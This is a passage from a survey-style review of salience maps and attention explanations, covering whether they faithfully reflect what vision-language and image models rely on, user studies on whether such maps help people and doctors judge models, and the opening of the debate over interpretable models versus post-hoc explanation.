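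One proposed solution is to train the model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement as something a developer can adjust. But maps can agree and still be wrong. All five of Clark and colleagues' methods agreed about the watermark and were wrong. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows mathematically that methods which obey the usual axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar scores, so their agreement may reflect the shared axioms more than anything about the network.

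Disagreement can also come from the networks themselves. Suppose the word "phone" and a picture of a phone nearly always appear together, and two equally accurate networks use them differently, one relying mostly on the word and the other mostly on the picture. A faithful ranking must put the word first for one network and the picture first for the other. A ranking that stays the same for both must therefore be wrong about one of them or call the two features tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties) at once.

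## Do the maps show what vision-language models rely on?

Researchers developed most of these tests on networks that sort inputs into classes. A vision-language model instead takes any question about a picture and answers in words. Since 2025, researchers have checked its maps in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of a bakery and asks for the bakery's name. A deletion test covers the region the map marks, repeats the question, and checks whether the answer changes. An overlap test checks whether the map marks the sign over the door. A correctness test checks whether the model is right more often when its maps have a certain shape, such as one bright spot instead of several.

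Only the deletion test is about faithfulness. If the model took the name from a delivery van parked outside, a faithful map marks the van and fails the overlap test. If the model answered wrongly because it misread the sign, a faithful map still marks the sign.

### Covering the marked region

*AnswerMap* compares the methods most directly. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, divided each picture into an 8 by 8 grid, and painted the eight cells with the highest scores grey. Then they asked the questions again and counted how many answers changed. The table shows the percentage that changed for Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model with about four billion weights. TextVQA questions are about writing in photographs, and GQA questions are about objects and how they relate to each other.

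| Map that chose the region | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted relevance (Chefer and colleagues) | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Token Activation Map | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| (Random region) | 8.2% | 4.5% |

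Attention maps did badly on both datasets. On TextVQA, deleting the region picked out by the best layer changed more than twice as many answers as deleting a random region, but only about a third as many as using AnswerMap. On GQA, all three attention maps did worse than random. The comparison is slightly unfair to attention, because the researchers chose the "best" layer by how well its map matched the places the model pointed to in another set of pictures, and a different layer might do better at deletion.

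AnswerMap's lead over occlusion is less certain. The researchers repeated the TextVQA test on versions of Qwen3-VL with 8 and 30 billion weights and on InternVL3.5-8B. AnswerMap changed between 46% and 51% of the answers, and occlusion came within one percentage point of it each time, a difference of two or three answers in a set of 400 questions. AnswerMap's main advantage over occlusion is that it needs less computation.

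The researchers also removed the whole picture to see which answers depended on it. For Qwen3-VL-4B, their figures imply that about one in nine correct TextVQA answers stayed the same without it. Covering AnswerMap's region changed 57% of the answers that depended on the picture. Among the answers that didn't, covering that region changed 22%, and covering a random region changed 2%.

That 22% is odd, because the model gives the same answers without a picture. The rest of the picture may be misleading it. Without a picture, the model might correctly guess "Coca-Cola" from the wording of the question. With only the logo covered, it might read another label on the shelf behind and answer "Pepsi". Covering the logo would then change the answer even though the model didn't need the logo to get it right. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise a similar doubt about benchmark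 scores in general, since a model may score highly without relying on visual evidence.

### An explanation or a new judgement?

AnswerMap's success at deletion is surprising because the software builds the map by having the model judge only whether each of 16 strips contains the thing in the query. The model never sees the whole picture or answers the original question during this process. The map therefore collects 16 new judgements from the same network rather than tracing the computation that led to the answer.

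These judgements must depend on the picture, as the paper argues. Every strip comes with the same question and no indication of its position, so a bias in the language model can brighten or darken the whole map but can't move its peak. A blank picture does give a flat map. But this doesn't show that the original answer depended on the picture. If a model answers "yellow" to a question about a banana because of the word "banana", AnswerMap will still highlight the banana. In the paper's own results, the height of the map's peak predicted whether an answer had needed the picture no better than chance (0.49, where 0.5 is chance).

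Such a map can pass a deletion test because the answer to a TextVQA question is usually written in one place. A person or a different model could find and mark that place, and covering it would still change many answers. A good control would be to cover the regions marked by one model's map and ask another model the question. If this changed as many answers as using the second model's own maps, the test would mainly show where the information is in the picture, not how a particular model used it.

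The researchers' other test has a similar limit. They asked the model to point to an object and checked whether the point fell where the map was bright. A score of 1 means the map always ranks the chosen cell above a random cell, and 0.5 is chance. On one set of 800 object descriptions, AnswerMap scored 0.82, occlusion 0.65 and the best attention layer 0.38. But "is it in this strip?" and "where is it?" are nearly the same question, so a high score mostly shows that the model answers them consistently.

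The maps can still be useful. When asked whether certain objects were in a picture, Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" 4,006 times, and 223 of those claims were false. The false claims tended to have weaker peaks, and peak height separated them from true claims with a score of 0.83 on the same scale. Covering the peak reversed 70% of the false claims, while covering a random region reversed 11%. So even a false claim often depended on a particular part of the picture, and someone who wants to know why the model went wrong could start there.

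The paper also reports that giving the model a close-up of the marked region corrected half of its 42 wrong answers on 500 TextVQA questions. But a random close-up corrected 38% of them. The marked close-ups also made some right answers wrong, so overall accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.4%, a gain of four questions.

### Patches that attract attention to no purpose

Attention maps do badly largely because a few image patches get a great deal of attention whatever the question is. Researchers had already found such attention sinks in language models, often at a comma, a line break or the marker that opens a text. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to images and named these patches visual attention sinks.

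Patches unrelated to the question can dominate an attention map. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bits, Not Boxes*, asked Qwen3-VL-8B about objects in everyday photographs and averaged its attention over all layers. The brightest patch was in the top left corner for 89% of the questions. The brightest patch lay on the object only 9.7% of the time, while a patch picked at random would have done so 19.3% of the time. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) examined four open models and also found too much attention along the borders of pictures.

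Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* that image patches become sinks when their keys happen to point in the same direction as the key of the sink in the text. That key attracts almost every query, whatever the query is about. When they gave eight random patches the text sink's key, those patches drew 91% to 97% of the attention within the picture.

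To remove a sink, they change its key $k_j$ in that one direction:

$$k_j\leftarrow k_j-\big(\langle k_j,\hat u\rangle-m\big)\,\hat u$$

Here $\hat u$ is the direction of the text sink's key, the angle brackets give how far $k_j$ extends in that direction, and $m$ is the median of this measure over all patches. For example, if $\hat u$ is the first axis, $m$ is 0.5 and a sink has the key (5, 2), the new key is (0.5, 2). The edit does not change the patch's value vector, so the patch can still pass on the information it holds.

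Seven of the ten models tested had strong sinks, which held between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the picture. In four of the seven, the edit changed the map greatly. The share of questions for which the brightest patch was on the object rose from 0% to 47% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0% to 72% in InternVL3.5-8B. Yet the four models gave the same answers as before in 94% to 99% of cases, and their accuracy changed by at most three points.

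The sinks pass on almost no information, much like the separator tokens in BERT. The raw map is therefore unfaithful, because most of its brightness falls on patches that hardly affect the answer. The edited map looks far more sensible, but that alone doesn't make it faithful. The object gets about as much attention as before the edit, because the attention taken from the visual sinks goes back to the text sink. The object looks brighter only because the corner of the picture no longer sets the top of the colour scale.

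The three remaining models with strong sinks, all from the Gemma-4 family, behave differently. Most of their layers can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, so the question's tokens can't attend to the sink in the text, and a few image patches act as sinks instead. These patches have values of ordinary size, and the models use what they pass on. Software that treats every sink as noise would therefore delete real contributions from a Gemma-4 map.

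### Finding the object

Fu and colleagues remove the sinks by comparing two runs of the model. One run has the user's question and the other has a general request to describe the picture. If $P(n)$ is patch $n$'s share of the attention within the picture, the patch's score is

$$d(n)=\log_2 P_{\text{question}}(n)-\log_2 P_{\text{general}}(n)$$

A sink that holds 60% in both runs scores 0, while a patch that rises from 2% to 8% scores 2 because its share has doubled twice. The full method, WhereBits, combines the scores from many layers and gives more weight to those where questions shift attention around the picture most.

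Across six models, the brightest patch of a WhereBits map fell on the right object for an average of 72% of questions about everyday photographs, compared with 22% for averaged attention and 20% for a random patch. WhereBits also ranked first when Fu and colleagues removed and restored parts of these photographs and measured the effect on the model's first answer token.

On TextVQA, however, four other maps, including plain averaged attention, did better than WhereBits at removal and restoration. Fu and colleagues compared the maps on 200 questions for each of three models, and they don't know why the order changed. They note that the four maps keep the total amount of attention in their scores, while WhereBits largely discards it. The results show that a map can find objects three times as often as another and still be worse at marking what an answer depends on.

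Some attention helps a model locate objects. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) traces the attention on a described object to a small group of attention heads, the parallel attention operations within each layer. In the paper's examples, masking these heads removed the attention from the object, and the model then drew its box in the wrong place. This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the model and observed its output. But the task was to locate an object, and answering a question about a bakery's name may not depend on the same heads.

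Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, ask directly whether the patches that affect a model's output lie on the object. They use causal tracing, which takes three runs. The first run uses the original picture and the second a damaged copy. The third also uses the damaged copy, but the software replaces the numbers at one position in one layer with those from the original run. With $s$ for the model's output score, the position's contribution is

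$$\Gamma=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{damaged}}}{s_{\text{original}}-s_{\text{damaged}}}$$

If the score is 10 for the original, 2 for the damaged copy and 4 after the replacement, the replacement at that position restores a quarter of the lost score.

In 100 samples from CLIP, the correlation between a position's contribution and its overlap with the object was only 0.06. In six larger models, it ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that positions can matter a great deal to the output without lying on the object. They call the evidence preliminary and plan to test more generations of models and other kinds of image encoder.

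The overlap measure also weakens the result. It is the area that a patch shares with the object's box, divided by the total area that the two cover. A patch that lies entirely inside a box 20 times its size therefore has an overlap of only 0.05. The paper's main example of a mismatch is a position with a contribution of 0.72 and an overlap of 0.049, but that position could be in the middle of the target. Other highly ranked positions had no overlap, so the mismatch is probably real, but the measure exaggerates it.

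Even a true correlation of zero wouldn't prove that the model doesn't rely on the object. By the later layers, a patch of sky may carry information about the lady standing below it. If 20 patches show the same lady, restoring just one of them may have little effect.

### Sharp maps and correct answers

Many people assume that a model whose attention concentrates on one spot is more likely to be right than one whose attention is scattered. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, May 2026) and *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, June 2026) both test this assumption. They count as one study because they link to the same code and report identical correlations from the same number of questions. All seven of the first paper's authors are also among the second's nine.

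Mann and colleagues tested three open models with 3 to 7 billion weights on 3,090 questions. They kept the patches that hold the top 30% of the attention and counted the separate clusters these formed. They also measured how widely the attention was spread. Neither measure correlated significantly with correctness (0.001 for the number of clusters and −0.012 for the spread). A classifier they trained on 11 features of the attention maps told right answers from wrong ones only 52% to 55% of the time.

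Attention does carry some information about correctness, though. A more powerful classifier given attention from all 32 layers of one model scored 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given the model's hidden states from a single layer scored 0.96. Agreement between ten sampled answers to the same question also predicted correctness much better than the shape of the map did, with a correlation of 0.43. Asking the question several times is therefore a better way to judge whether to trust an answer than studying the heat map.

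When the researchers masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8 points in one model and 11 in another. They conclude that the model needs attention to extract features from the picture, even though the shape of the attention doesn't predict correctness. Both results can hold, since a model can depend on a region and still misread it. But the drops are measured against intact pictures, and masking any 30% of a picture might lower accuracy somewhat. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) shows why a comparison with random masks matters, because masking the regions that a specially trained component attended to caused a 47-point drop, compared with 6 points for random regions.

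Clusters and spread also don't measure where the attention is. A map with one bright attention sink in the corner looks perfectly focused, so it's not surprising that focus doesn't predict correctness.

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pictures in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, and compared the attention on that evidence with the attention elsewhere. In the deeper layers, the evidence got more attention than the rest of the picture, whether or not the model answered correctly. Morais and colleagues found much the same pattern in audio-language models.

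Liu and colleagues then took the regions that received the most deep-layer attention and highlighted them in the image itself, which improved accuracy across several families of models. The improvement shows that these regions held useful information and suggests that the models had not been making full use of it. A bright region in such a map may therefore mark information that the model should have relied on but didn't.

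*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports that four models with 7 to 13 billion weights gave nearly identical attention to real objects and invented ones. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the differences between two almost identical pictures and found two kinds of failure. Sometimes the attention map was dark where the pictures differed, and the model apparently guessed. At other times the map was bright in the right place, but the model described the change wrongly. An overlap test would detect only the first kind of failure.

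### The same map with different answers

A bright region shows at most where the model got its information, not what the information was. *Beyond Attention Maps* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used medical scans of the liver, brain and breast to separate the two. Doctors often scan a patient before and after injecting a contrast agent, which makes some tissues stand out. Both scans show the same anatomy in the same place, so the researchers could ask a model the same question about each.

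A model got some questions wrong from the plain scan but right from the contrast scan. In one example, it reported a single tumour in a liver from the plain scan and several from the contrast scan. The attention maps for the two scans looked very similar.

To find out what made the difference, the researchers transferred either the model's attention weights or its values between the scans. The attention weights set how much the model takes from each patch, and the values are the information it takes. The table gives the change in accuracy on the liver questions.

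| Model | What they transferred | From contrast scan to plain scan | From plain scan to contrast scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Attention weights | +22 points | −8 points |
| Qwen3-VL | Values | +38 points | −25 points |
| MedGemma | Attention weights | +35 points | −12 points |
| MedGemma | Values | +58 points | −32 points |

The values mattered more in every comparison. An attention heat map leaves them out, so it can't show why the model answered differently for the two scans.

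Transferring the attention weights also corrected between a fifth and a third of the wrong answers, even though the maps looked alike. The choice of questions may explain some of these corrections. The model got all of them wrong from the plain scan, so any disturbance could only raise its accuracy, and for many questions it gave the right and wrong answers similar probabilities. In Qwen3-VL, transferring the values raised the probability of the correct answer by only 5.5 percentage points on average, yet corrected 38% of the answers.

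The similarity of the maps is also less striking than it sounds, and it is much weaker evidence than the swaps. Zhao and colleagues trained one model on plain scans and another on contrast scans, and describe the two models' maps as similar because their cosine similarity was 0.65 (1 means the maps have the same proportions). But attention weights can't be negative, which raises this measure. Two unrelated maps with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have an average similarity of 0.75.

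### Some inputs and some models

A map can be faithful for one input and not for another. *AnswerMap* reports that *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (Xurui Song, Weishi Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this for attention, and also found that often no attended region is necessary by itself, as in the toy network where either cue is enough.

An average can hide differences between kinds of question. If deleting the marked region changes every answer to one kind and no answer to another, the average for an even mixture is 50%, which describes neither. Deleting the region marked by AnswerMap changed 53% of the answers about writing but only 22% of those about objects and relations. Within TextVQA, it changed 64% of the answers for the third of maps with the highest peaks and 44% for the third with the lowest. A low peak is therefore a weak sign that a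 map may be unreliable.

The results also come from fairly small models. Fu and colleagues' models had between 256 million and 8 billion weights, and those in the sink experiments had 2 to 12 billion. *AnswerMap* tested models with up to 30 billion weights, but for the larger ones it reports deletion results only for AnswerMap, occlusion and random regions. So the low deletion scores for attention and for gradient-weighted relevance come from a single model with 4 billion weights. The differences between Gemma-4 and the other families show that results for one design don't necessarily carry over to another of similar size.

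Even less is known about closed frontier models, because outside researchers can't draw attention maps or swap values without the weights. Lv and colleagues included three closed models but could study only their replies. *AnswerMap* shows a few maps for OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, made through the company's commercial interface, but gives no deletion rates for it. These rates would be fairly easy to measure, because a deletion test doesn't need the weights.

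## Do salience maps help people judge a model?

Tests of faithfulness compare a map with a network, without anyone having to use the map. Studies with people can measure at least four other things: whether people like an explanation, whether it helps them predict what the model will do, whether they make better decisions with it, and whether it helps them find a hidden fault. It's easy to mistake success at one for success at another. The measures listed in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) range from participants' opinions about whether a system detects brain tumours well to doctors' accuracy with and without AI support.

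### What people like

In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues surveyed 455 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each question showed an input, a network's prediction and two explanations, and participants picked the better one. The inputs were photographs, tweets, recordings of single spoken words, and heartbeat traces. Most of the explanations marked parts of the input, as LIME and SHAP do. Explanation by example instead showed the training inputs most similar to the new one, as measured at the network's last filter layer.

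When examples were one of the two options, participants chose them 90% of the time for photographs, 85% for heartbeats and 71% for spoken words, but only 44% for tweets. For tweets they preferred LIME's coloured words, which they chose in 70% of the comparisons that included them. Jeyakumar and colleagues point out that tweets the network treats as similar can look unrelated to a person.

They also noticed that people may dislike a map because of what it reveals, such as a network relying on the sky to recognise an aeroplane. Example images avoid this problem only because they don't show which part of the picture mattered. Three photographs of ships make the prediction "ship" feel reasonable, whether the network used the hull or the water.

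Medical studies often ask experts for similar judgements. *PulmoX-Net* reports that clinicians gave 100 heat maps of chest X-rays an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 maps came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so the score doesn't measure whether the maps would help a doctor notice a mistake by the network.

### Predicting the model's answers

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people could predict the behavior of a network that answers questions about pictures. Each of 280 participants saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different pictures. Some predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. The first 50 pictures were for practice.

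Participants who saw the result after each practice picture later predicted the network's success or failure with 76% accuracy, compared with 63% for those who didn't. This feedback also raised accuracy at predicting the network's exact answer from 21% to 51%. Attention maps, Grad-CAM maps and a bar chart of the network's confidence made no statistically significant difference, with or without feedback.

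This makes sense, because much of what participants had to learn was about the network's overall behavior. The network usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the picture showed. Participants could learn this quickly from fifty results, but not from a map of one picture. Still, the maps contained some useful information. A small network trained on the questions and Grad-CAM maps predicted failures with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% for one trained on the questions and ordinary image features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried the task themselves and found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

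Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, explain why attention maps can mislead people. Their participants expected a correct answer when the map highlighted the part of the picture a person would look at. But the network's maps matched human attention almost equally well for right and wrong answers (average correlations of 0.32 and 0.31). In one example, the map highlighted a dump truck, but the network identified it as a pickup. Participants predicted the network's success or failure with 56.9% accuracy when they saw attention maps and 57.2% when they didn't.

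The researchers then trained a second network to predict when the first would fail, and used Grad-CAM to show which regions led to that prediction. Participants who saw these "error maps" along with improved attention maps were right about 60% of the time. The paper's summary describes a 30% improvement, but its results table shows a gain of three percentage points. With one of the two combinations tested, participants recognised more of the network's failures (60% instead of 49%) but fewer of its successes (60% instead of 64%), so they may partly have just become more suspicious of the network.

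A map can also be helpful without being faithful. Ray and colleagues describe a trick that draws a bright spot in the centre whenever the second network predicts a correct answer, and a random map otherwise. It scored far higher than any real map on their automatic measure of helpfulness. A green or red light would convey the same information without implying that it showed which parts of the image the network used.

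*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) had a more positive result. Explanations helped people predict whether a system's answers were accurate, especially when the answers were wrong. The study used several types of explanation, so the improvement may not come from the heat maps.

### Deciding with a model's help

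Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, had 1,058 people guess the ages of faces in photographs. Some saw a network's guess, and some of those also saw a salience map. The map came from the same network, from a faulty network trained to use the background, or from a random generator that ignored the picture. One group saw no map but was told the AI's name was Pat.

| What participants saw with the photograph | Average error in years |
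|---|---|
| Nothing else | 10.0 |
| The network's guess | 8.4 |
| The guess and the network's own map | 8.0 |
| The guess and a map from the faulty network | 8.5 |
| The guess and a random map | 8.7 |
| The guess, from an AI named Pat | 8.0 |
| (The network without a person) | 8.5 |

The network's guess helped, but adding a map made no significant difference, and the real map did no better than giving the network the name Pat. The experiment could reliably detect a difference of one year, but the real map may still have a smaller benefit.

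Bad maps also didn't significantly reduce people's trust, measured by how close their guesses were to the network's. Participants rated how clear and reasonable the explanations seemed on a seven-point scale, giving the real maps 5.4, the faulty network's maps 5.1 and the random maps 4.7. One participant thought the AI had done a poor job of recognising faces but followed it because the ages sounded right. That was quite sensible, because all the guesses came from the good network and rejecting them would usually have made the results worse. But the same reasoning would lead people to ignore a map that correctly showed a network was bad.

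*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but mostly weren't specialists. For each of 80 X-rays, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants judged whether it was present. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both.

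Across all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Written explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. When participants ranked the AIs, 39% put the one with written explanations first, 40% chose the combination, and only 7% chose heat maps alone. Participants also thought the AI was less accurate with heat maps than with text, although its accuracy was the same.

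The effect of the heat maps depended on their medical content, which three radiologists had rated. Explanations helped participants judge the AI when it was right and the explanation was good, or when it was wrong and the explanation was poor. In these cases, maps and text together beat text alone by 7.1 points and maps alone by 4.5. But when the AI was right and its map was poor, or it was wrong and its map looked medically sound, maps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. A doctor who doesn't yet know the diagnosis can't tell which situation applies. Explanations also slowed decisions, from an average of 36 seconds with no explanation to 43 with both map and text.

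Written explanations can also leave out things that affected the model's answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which software removes one object, such as a backpack, from a picture and measures how much a model's answer probabilities change. The explanations from eight vision-language models sometimes omitted an object whose removal changed the probabilities a lot, and mentioned one whose removal hardly changed them. The test involved no users, and Kayser and colleagues used a much smaller model. Newer models write more fluently, which could make over-reliance worse.

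Other clinical studies are more encouraging. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists reviewed 912 CT images. With Grad-CAM maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter. However, they always read the images without the maps first, so some of the improvement may have come from having seen the images before. Showing each radiologist the maps on the first reading for half the images would have separated the two effects.

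*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) reports that healthcare providers overstated the urgency of referrals less often with an interpretable model's help than without AI. They also followed the AI's advice more closely when it came with an explanation. This was probably a good thing in this case, since the AI alone did better than the people it assisted.

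### When the map disagrees with the doctor

In medicine, researchers often check salience maps against regions that experts have marked. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods this way on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and three others did the same independently to show how closely experts agree.

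Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap with the outlines was on average 27% lower than that of the second group of radiologists. Its brightest point also fell inside the outline 29% less often than the point those radiologists chose. Small or irregular findings were the hardest, partly because the maps are coarse. When a 14 by 14 map is stretched over an X-ray of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, each cell is about 143 pixels wide. On two of the ten findings, however, Grad-CAM overlapped with the outlines better than the second group did.

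A map's disagreement with an expert doesn't show whether the map or the model is at fault. Suppose a network correctly reports a collapsed lung, and the map highlights a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. If the network relied on the tube, the map is faithful and has exposed a serious fault, since the network may miss untreated patients. If the network used the edge of the lung instead, the map is wrong and could lead a hospital to reject a good model. Saporta and colleagues call this the "nightmare scenario". Both the map and the model could also be wrong. The map looks the same in all three cases, so someone has to intervene to distinguish them, for example by covering the tube and running the network again.

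Sometimes neither is at fault. The network was very good at detecting support devices, a category that includes tubes and pacemakers, but the brightest point of its map fell inside the radiologists' outline only 36% of the time. This may be partly because a network can recognise a device from one end, while a radiologist outlines all of it. Agreement with an expert, as in LEMON's chest X-ray test, doesn't prove that a map is faithful either, because a map that highlights the lungs on every X-ray will often match the expert.

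The comparison is harder when doctors use several scans of the same patient. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) tested 16 salience methods on a network that grades brain tumours from four types of MRI scan. They also asked six neurosurgeons, five of them still in training, how well the maps matched their clinical judgement. One said they spent 90% of their reading time on T1C, a scan that uses a contrast agent. A map that marks the tumour perfectly could therefore still conflict with a doctor's judgement if it emphasises a scan the doctor relies on less.

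To measure both, Jin and colleagues score a map by

$$\text{MSFI}=\frac{\sum_m\varphi_m s_m}{\sum_m\varphi_m}$$

where $s_m$ is the share of the map's brightness on scan $m$ that falls inside the tumour, and $\varphi_m$ is the scan's importance to the network. If two scans have importances of 0.3 and 0.1, and shares of 0.8 and 0.4, the score is $(0.24+0.04)/0.4=0.7$.

To test faithfulness, they trained a second network on artificial tumours whose shape always matched their grade on T1C scans but matched only 70% of the time on FLAIR scans. The network was 99% accurate when only T1C showed the correct shape and 0% accurate when only FLAIR did, so it relied on T1C. A faithful map should concentrate on the tumour in T1C, but the best method scored 0.49 and 14 of the 16 scored below 0.25. SmoothGrad, which the neurosurgeons had rated highest on average for real scans, scored 0.03. The methods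 did better at ranking whole scans, and most roughly matched each scan's importance to the first network.

The neurosurgeons hardly agreed about which maps were good (0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Maps for correct and incorrect predictions had overlapping scores, so a doctor couldn't reliably spot an error from a map's quality. Yet Jin and colleagues noticed that doctors tended to assume the maps were completely faithful, and accepted or rejected the AI's suggestion depending on how plausible the map looked.

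### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

Maps can help people recognise the better of two models. Selvaraju and colleagues showed people explanations from a strong image network and a weaker one. People rated the strong network as clearly more reliable when they saw maps from a version of Grad-CAM that adds fine detail from guided backpropagation, but only slightly more reliable when they saw maps from guided backpropagation alone.

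A specific fault is harder to find when people don't know what to look for. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained normal networks and faulty ones that relied on a planted cue: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a network that recognises dog breeds. They warned one group about possible false cues but not the other.

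Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. SmoothGrad produced ordinary salience maps. TCAV measured how much the network relied on concepts named in advance, such as stripes. The third method listed the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
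|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants clearly rejected the faulty network only when they had both a warning and TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked without a warning. That slightly understates SmoothGrad's effect, because people without a warning rated the faulty network 3 with the maps and 4 without them, a statistically significant difference. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the maps seem to have made people less confident in the network without convincing them to reject it.

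False alarms may be one reason. The researchers compared each map of a dog picture with the text tag to an ideal map that marked only the tag. SmoothGrad maps had an average similarity to the ideal of 0.76 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.73 for networks that didn't. Plain gradients scored 0.71 and 0.76, so the tag stood out more when the network didn't rely on it. This matches what Clark and colleagues later found with watermarks. For the blurred background, no map reliably revealed the fault.

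*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be effective even when the cue is unknown. Adebayo and colleagues also accept that maps can help confirm a suspected visible cue, if the user makes them for pictures that contain it. But a user who suspects a cue can test for it more directly, as the researchers did to sort their own networks. They added the cue to pictures without it and counted how often the prediction switched to the class the cue was supposed to indicate. The faulty networks switched more than 85% of the time and the sound ones less than 10%.

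## Are models built to be interpretable less accurate?

Since salience maps rarely help people find a fault they don't already suspect, an alternative is to use a model that people can read directly. The usual objection is that such models predict less accurately. The statistician Leo Breiman argued this in 2001, with measurements to support it.

### Trees and forests

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of simple questions. In the late 1970s, Breiman built one to find out why criminal cases in Colorado took so long, and one of its questions was whether the case came from District N, where delays were longer. When he showed the tree to the state's judges, he overheard one tell another that it confirmed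 a suspicion about District N. A random forest combines the votes of 50 or 100 such trees, each built with some randomness, which is too many for anyone to follow at once.

| Task | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Satellite data | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
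| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% |

He called the conflict the Occam dilemma and advised analysts to aim for accuracy first, then try to understand the model. He was making the case for post-hoc explanation almost two decades before the influencer study.

Breiman's best example uses data on 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables. Logistic regression, which uses the sigmoid function to turn a weighted sum into a probability, predicted survival with an error of 17.4%, while a random forest had an error of 12.3%. To see which variables the forest relied on, he shuffled each one among the patients in turn and measured how much the error rose. It rose most for variables 12 and 17, although 7 and 11 had seemed most important judging by the regression's coefficients. A forest that used only variable 12, or only variable 17, had an error of 14.3%, compared with 22.9% for a regression on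 7 and 11.

So a post-hoc method found something that the readable model's coefficients had hidden. But the example also weakens the dilemma. A model with one input can be drawn as a single curve, however many trees produced it, so the forest on variable 12 is easy to read. It beat the full regression and trailed the full forest by two points, or about three patients. (Breiman chose the variable using the same patients, which probably flatters it a little.)

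The best-known chart of the trade-off comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which used it in 2016 to announce a programme on explainable AI. It showed performance falling as explainability rose across different kinds of model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the axes had no numbers and that the chart was not based on data. She also asks whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

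### What Rudin claims

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, claims that interpretable models don't necessarily predict less well. She also claims that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model it explains. These claims are easy to confuse, but a person could accept either one and reject the other.

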